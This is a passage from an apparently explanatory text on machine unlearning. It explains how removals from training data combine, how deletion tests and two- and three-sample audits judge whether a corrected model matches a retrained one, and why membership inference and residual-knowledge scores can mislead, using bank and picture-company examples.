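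This version makes it easy to combine removals from separate parts of the data, such as toxic language in text and inappropriate content in images. If the parts are independent, the combined distance is the square root of the sum of the squared distances. Suppose a developer edits four parts and allows b = 0.5 in each. The total variation distance between the edited and wanted data is at most 0.20 for each part, but for all four together b is 1 and the maximum is 0.38. Sixteen such edits would give b = 2 and a maximum of 0.68. Because individually acceptable amounts of damage can add up, the developer should set a limit for all the edits together.

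When many parts each contribute a small amount, the combined difficulty of the guessing game approaches one of a limited family of curves, including the one for bell curves, much as sums of many small random effects approach a bell curve. The combination rule does not apply directly to several unwanted topics in the same collection of text, because the topics are not independent parts of each example. For that case, Pandey's definition sets a separate condition for each topic.

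### Methods that assume similar data

In the CIFAR-10 experiments on biased deletion, randomly removing up to 10,000 images produced a KL divergence of at most 0.00002. Biased removal produced a divergence of 0.104, several thousand times larger. A method tested only on random removals, such as Ahmed and colleagues' estimate of the Hessian from the forget set, has therefore had almost no shift to correct. Structured removal also makes the update step longer, which magnifies the error in that Hessian estimate.

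Methods that use the forget set as a stand-in for the retain set work better when the two sets are similar, but gradient ascent works worse. Good results on random removals are therefore a poor predictor of performance on structured ones, and the ranking of two methods may reverse from one to the other.

An organisation with the model and the forget set can roughly judge the size of the shift before choosing a method by summing the removed examples' gradients. If the gradients nearly cancel, as they did for the bank's random deletion, the parameters probably need to change only a little. A sum that is large relative to the number of deletions suggests a structured removal, for which a single step may be inadequate.

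Even a perfect match to the retrained model may be undesirable if most deletions come from one group. *Group-Robust Machine Unlearning* (2025) finds that performance for such a group falls, and proposes giving more weight to its remaining examples during retraining. For example, if half of the bank's country borrowers withdraw their records, the bank can count each remaining country loan twice. This restores country loans to their original 40% share without using any deleted record. The borrowers who left asked the bank only to forget their own loans, so maintaining its service to other country borrowers is consistent with their requests.

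## Testing whether the corrected model matches a retrained one

Most of the results above come from comparisons with a retrained model, which a company cannot produce if it has lost its training data. It can still run some checks, and the right one depends on whether the company wanted to change what the model produces in general or to remove particular records.

### The average density ratio

Kong and Alfeld propose a deletion test for generative models that needs no retrained model. The tester draws m samples from the model in question and averages the logarithm of the density ratio over them:

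LR = (1/m) · [sum of ln ρ(y) over the samples y].

The original model often generates the kinds of examples that the deletion made rarer, so the average of log(p̂_r/p̂) over its samples has a negative expected value, −KL(p̂ ‖ p̂_r). For samples from the retrained model, the expected value is positive, KL(p̂_r ‖ p̂). When the ratio is exact, no other test separates the two models better, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

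For the picture company, the calculation is as follows.

| | ln ρ | Share, original model | Share, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes | 0.182 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Animals | 0.080 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Portraits | −0.981 | 0.2 | 0.075 |
| Expected LR | | −0.081 | 0.062 |

If the company generates 100 pictures and uses zero as the dividing line, it will mistake either model for the other about 3% of the time. With 400 pictures, the error rate is well under 0.1%. The company can calculate both expected values from the old model's samples by averaging ln ρ for the first and ρ · ln ρ for the second.

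The company does need the ratio, and Kong and Alfeld fit it using the retained data. Someone with only the forget set, the forget fraction and a good generator would have to use the subtraction described earlier, which can give negative ratios, and these have no logarithm.

Their main guarantee assumes that training estimates every density to within a factor c_N. Then, with high probability, some estimated ratio gives an LR within 2(ln c_N + ln c_{N−N′}) of the exact one. If both factors are 1.05, this bound is 0.195, more than the 0.143 gap between the company's two models. The factors would have to be below about 1.015 to keep both expected values on the correct side of zero. Another theorem requires only a small average error. If the estimated log-ratio is off by 0.003 on average under each model, the error in LR is at most 0.06 with 95% probability.

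In the experiments with points in a plane, the test clearly separated the original model from the retrained one for a wide range of classifiers. For the image generators, Kong and Alfeld computed LR 100 times, using 1,000 images each time. On MNIST, the averages for the two models were clearly apart in most cases. On Fashion-MNIST, they were apart for some deletions, such as 40% of the even or odd classes, but not obviously so for others, such as 10%.

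The Fashion-MNIST result is about what an ideal test would give. Deleting 10% of the even classes lowers their share of the data only from 50% to 47.4%, and with 1,000 images, a test using the exact ratio would still be wrong about 20% of the time. But on MNIST, larger deletions did not make the separation clearer, which suggests that the test was partly detecting ordinary differences between two separately trained networks. Comparing two networks trained on the same data would show how much those differences contribute to the separation.

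The test also assumes that the model is either the original or the retrained one, but a corrected model is neither. A generator that produced 98.3% animals, 1.7% portraits and no landscapes would have the same expected LR as the retrained model. A company that filters a model's outputs with an estimated ratio should not test them with the same estimate, because any error in the estimate would affect both the filter and the test.

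### When honest retrainings differ

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. TOFU's forget-quality score applies such a test to the answers of two models. A direct test of whether a method meets the definition of certified unlearning has to treat each trained model as a single observation, because the definition compares distributions of models.

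Suppose the bank retrains its model 500 times after deleting half of its defaulted loans. The estimated default rate in town averages 11.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points between runs. Another 500 runs with a different batch size (the number of examples per training step) average 11.2%. The difference is about eight times its standard error, so the test will almost certainly reject the claim that the distributions are the same. That rejection would be correct, even though neither group of models was trained on the deleted loans.

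Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, show that this happens in practice. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and removed ten random images. They generated 5,000 models by each method and ran the test ten times, with 500 models from each side. One version of their test uses the *hockey-stick divergence*, the largest value of P(T) − e^ε · Q(T) over all sets T of possible models. If this is zero with P and Q in either order, the unlearning meets the certified definition with δ = 0.

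The table shows how often they rejected each method.

| How they produced the model | Two-sample test, ε = 0 | Two-sample test, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on retained images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning influential neurons | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| SSD (shrinking influential weights) | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Random labels, then fine-tuning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Retraining for half as long | 100% | 100% | 0% |
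| Retraining with double the batch size | 100% | 40% | 0% |

At ε = 0.1, the test rejected actual retraining more often than pruning or random labels. Ribero and colleagues attribute this to the hypothesis being tested rather than the statistics. They would ideally test whether the unlearned model could have come from any training procedure that used only the retained data, but nobody has a practical way to do that.

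Their remedy is the three-sample test in the last column, which adds the original model to the comparison. It measures distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is based on how similar observations are within each set and across the two sets. An auditor rejects the unlearning only if the unlearned models are significantly closer to the original models than to the retrained ones.

This removes the false alarms but sets a much weaker standard. In the bank's case, the original rate was 20%, so a model that gave 15% would pass, although it had moved only a little over halfway towards the retrained model's rate. The experiment is also a poor test of the failures in the last column. Removing ten random images from 45,000 hardly changes the distribution of trained models, so the original and retrained models were probably very similar. If so, being slightly closer to the original is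 weak evidence of what remains of the ten images.

Ribero (2026) notes in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, a Google Research article about the work, that auditors often have neither the training data nor access to the model's internals. The three-sample test doesn't solve that problem, because it requires many retrained models. Sarmasarkar (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, presents another auditing method based on hypothesis testing, designed to find evidence that an unlearning claim is false. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that an organisation can make an auditable claim only about the algorithm it ran, and that the algorithm should allow outside scrutiny. An organisation without its data could still keep a record of the procedure, but the record would not show that the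 organisation had estimated the missing data well.

### What membership inference scores miss

The most common check is a membership inference attack, because it needs only the model, the removed records and some comparison data. People often take a success rate of 50% as a sign that unlearning worked. This is reasonable after a random removal if the attack compares removed records with new ones, because a retrained model has seen neither. But the attack must also have succeeded before unlearning, and it did not on the synthetic data of Basaran and colleagues.

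A good score on a random removal is weak evidence of how well a method handles a structured one. Suppose an attacker labels a loan as training data whenever the model's loss on it is below 1. The bank's original model gives defaults a probability of 20% in town and 30% in the country, so its losses on them are 1.61 and 1.20. After a correct removal of half the defaults, the losses are 2.20 and 1.73. All of these losses are above 1, so the attacker labels none of the deleted loans as training data before or after the removal, and the score looks perfect even if the bank has done nothing.

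A similar problem makes the score uninformative for a removed class. Lowering a single bias is enough to give the class a probability of zero, and the model's confidence in the correct label is then the same for images it trained on and images it never saw. The neighbouring-class attack avoids this problem by using the probabilities of the other classes.

The right target for a membership inference attack can be far from 50%. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) removed about half of the airplane images from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They trained their attack to distinguish training images from test images using the model's output probabilities.

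| Method | Errors on removed images | Removed images labelled as training data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| Retrained model | 9.5% | 77.5% | 93.3% |
| Fine-tuning on retained images | 0% | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 61.4% | 100% | 86.0% |
| SSD | 66.5% | 94.9% | 88.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 14.0% | 81.8% | 92.0% |

The attack labelled 77.5% of the removed images as training data in the retrained model, which had never seen them, so an unlearned model with a score of 50% would be further from retraining than NegGrad+ was. For gradient ascent, error and attack score gave conflicting results. The model misclassified far more of the removed images than the retrained model did, but the attack still labelled all of them as training data, perhaps because the model was still confident in its wrong answers.

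An attack's average success rate can also be close to chance even when a few people are badly exposed. If an attack identifies 10 of 1,000 deleted records with certainty and guesses at random on the other 990, its success rate is 50.5%.

### A score for each record

The 2023 NeurIPS competition measured ε separately for every removed photograph. Triantafillou and colleagues report that 1,121 teams made 1,923 submissions. For each photograph, the organisers collected the confidence that many unlearned models and many retrained models gave to the correct answer. They tried many simple rules for telling the two groups apart and kept the most successful one.

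With FPR and FNR as the rates of the two kinds of mistake, the estimate for one photograph is

ε̂ = the larger of ln[(1 − δ − FPR)/FNR] and ln[(1 − δ − FNR)/FPR].

If δ is 0 and the best rule makes each kind of mistake 20% of the time, ε̂ is ln 4, or about 1.39. Random guessing gives an ε̂ of 0. Some rules used one threshold, and others checked whether the confidence fell between two thresholds. The two-threshold rules were necessary because some unlearning methods produced confidences more tightly clustered than the retrained models', and a single threshold can miss that difference.

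The organisers combined these estimates into a score for forgetting. They then multiplied that score by two ratios of the unlearned model's accuracy to the retrained model's, one for the retained photographs and one for test photographs. Each method had to run in about a fifth of the time needed for retraining.

The best entries outscored the existing methods, and the leading methods kept the same order under several variations of the evaluation, including some that needed less computation. Two methods with similar overall values of ε could behave very differently on many individual photographs. An organisation could not use this procedure without its retained data, because every estimate depends on a set of models retrained on that data.

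### Noisy copies of the removed images

A model may misclassify a removed image but recognise a slightly altered copy of it. Hsu and colleagues call this *residual knowledge* and measure it with the ratio

r = P(unlearned model recognises a noisy copy) / P(retrained model recognises a noisy copy).

If the unlearned model recognises 60 of 100 noisy copies and the retrained model recognises 40, the ratio r is 1.5. This ratio is averaged over the forget set, and any value above 1 is treated as a privacy risk.

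The test used 100 noisy copies of each image at several noise levels. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the removed images showed residual knowledge at a noise level of about 0.03. Fine-tuning on the retained images alone left the ratio about as high as in the original model. Gradient ascent and SSD had ratios below 1 even without noise, because they had damaged the model's ability to recognise airplanes.

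The measure revealed a difference that the usual scores had missed. On a dataset of 1,000 images, a method based on a linear approximation of the network differed from the retrained model by an average of 3.2 points across accuracy and membership inference scores, and RURK, the method of Hsu and colleagues, differed by 2.6. But only the linear method's ratio stayed above 1.

RURK fine-tunes the model to lower its loss on retained images and raise it on the removed images and their noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, its ratio stayed close to 1 at low noise and fell below 1 at higher noise. Its average gap to the retrained model was 2.65 points, almost the same as NegGrad+ at 2.71. However, the RURK model had not relearned the removed images after 30 epochs, while the retrained model learned them in about 17. RURK seems to suppress those images more strongly than retraining would.

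A ratio above 1 can also be a false alarm. Suppose two models are both retrained without the removed data. The first recognises 60 noisy copies of one image and 40 of another, while the second recognises 40 and 60. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.67, which average 1.08, and the average is the same whichever model's counts are the numerators. Each model would therefore appear to have residual knowledge relative to the other. Testers should compare an unlearned model's ratio with that of a second retrained model.

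Hsu and colleagues also argue that certified unlearning cannot prevent such disagreements. Their proof assumes that the unlearned and retrained models disagree on at least half of all possible inputs. Even then, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, its lower bound on the probability of disagreement is at most about 3 in 100,000. A certificate also covers everything computed from a model, including its answers to noisy images. The experiments are better evidence of a problem than the theorem is, but they mostly concern methods without a meaningful certificate.

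### A matching distribution and a forgotten record

These tests measure two different things, and a model can pass on one and fail on the other.

Suppose the picture company's corrected generator produces landscapes, animals and portraits in exactly the right proportions, but one output in 10,000 is a copy of a deleted portrait. Even if the estimated density ratio for that portrait is as low as 0.001, these copies lower the expected LR by only about 0.0007. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is about 0.0095, so the test will not detect the difference. But if customers generate a million pictures, about 100 will be copies of that portrait.

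Suppose the company blocks every copy of the 140 deleted portraits but leaves the generator otherwise unchanged. About 20% of its output is still portraits, rather than 7.5%, so its LR stays close to −0.081 and the deletion test correctly shows that the distribution has not shifted. This might satisfy the people who asked for their portraits to be deleted, but not a developer who wanted the model to produce fewer portraits.

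One check for individual records compares the model's errors on the removed records with its errors on new records of the same kind. It requires neither retained data nor a retrained model. A retrained model was trained on neither group, so its errors on the two should be similar. If an age-prediction model is off by two years on a person's deleted photographs but by five on new photographs of the same person, it probably retains information from the deleted ones. A much larger error on the deleted photographs would suggest that unlearning went too far. The new photographs must resemble the deleted ones in other respects, such as lighting and the person's age.

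This check cannot show whether the model fits the post-removal distribution. If the bank deleted half of its defaulted loans but left its model unchanged, the model would give both the deleted town loans and new defaulted loans in town a default probability of 20%. The two groups would look the same, although the correct probability would be 11.1%.
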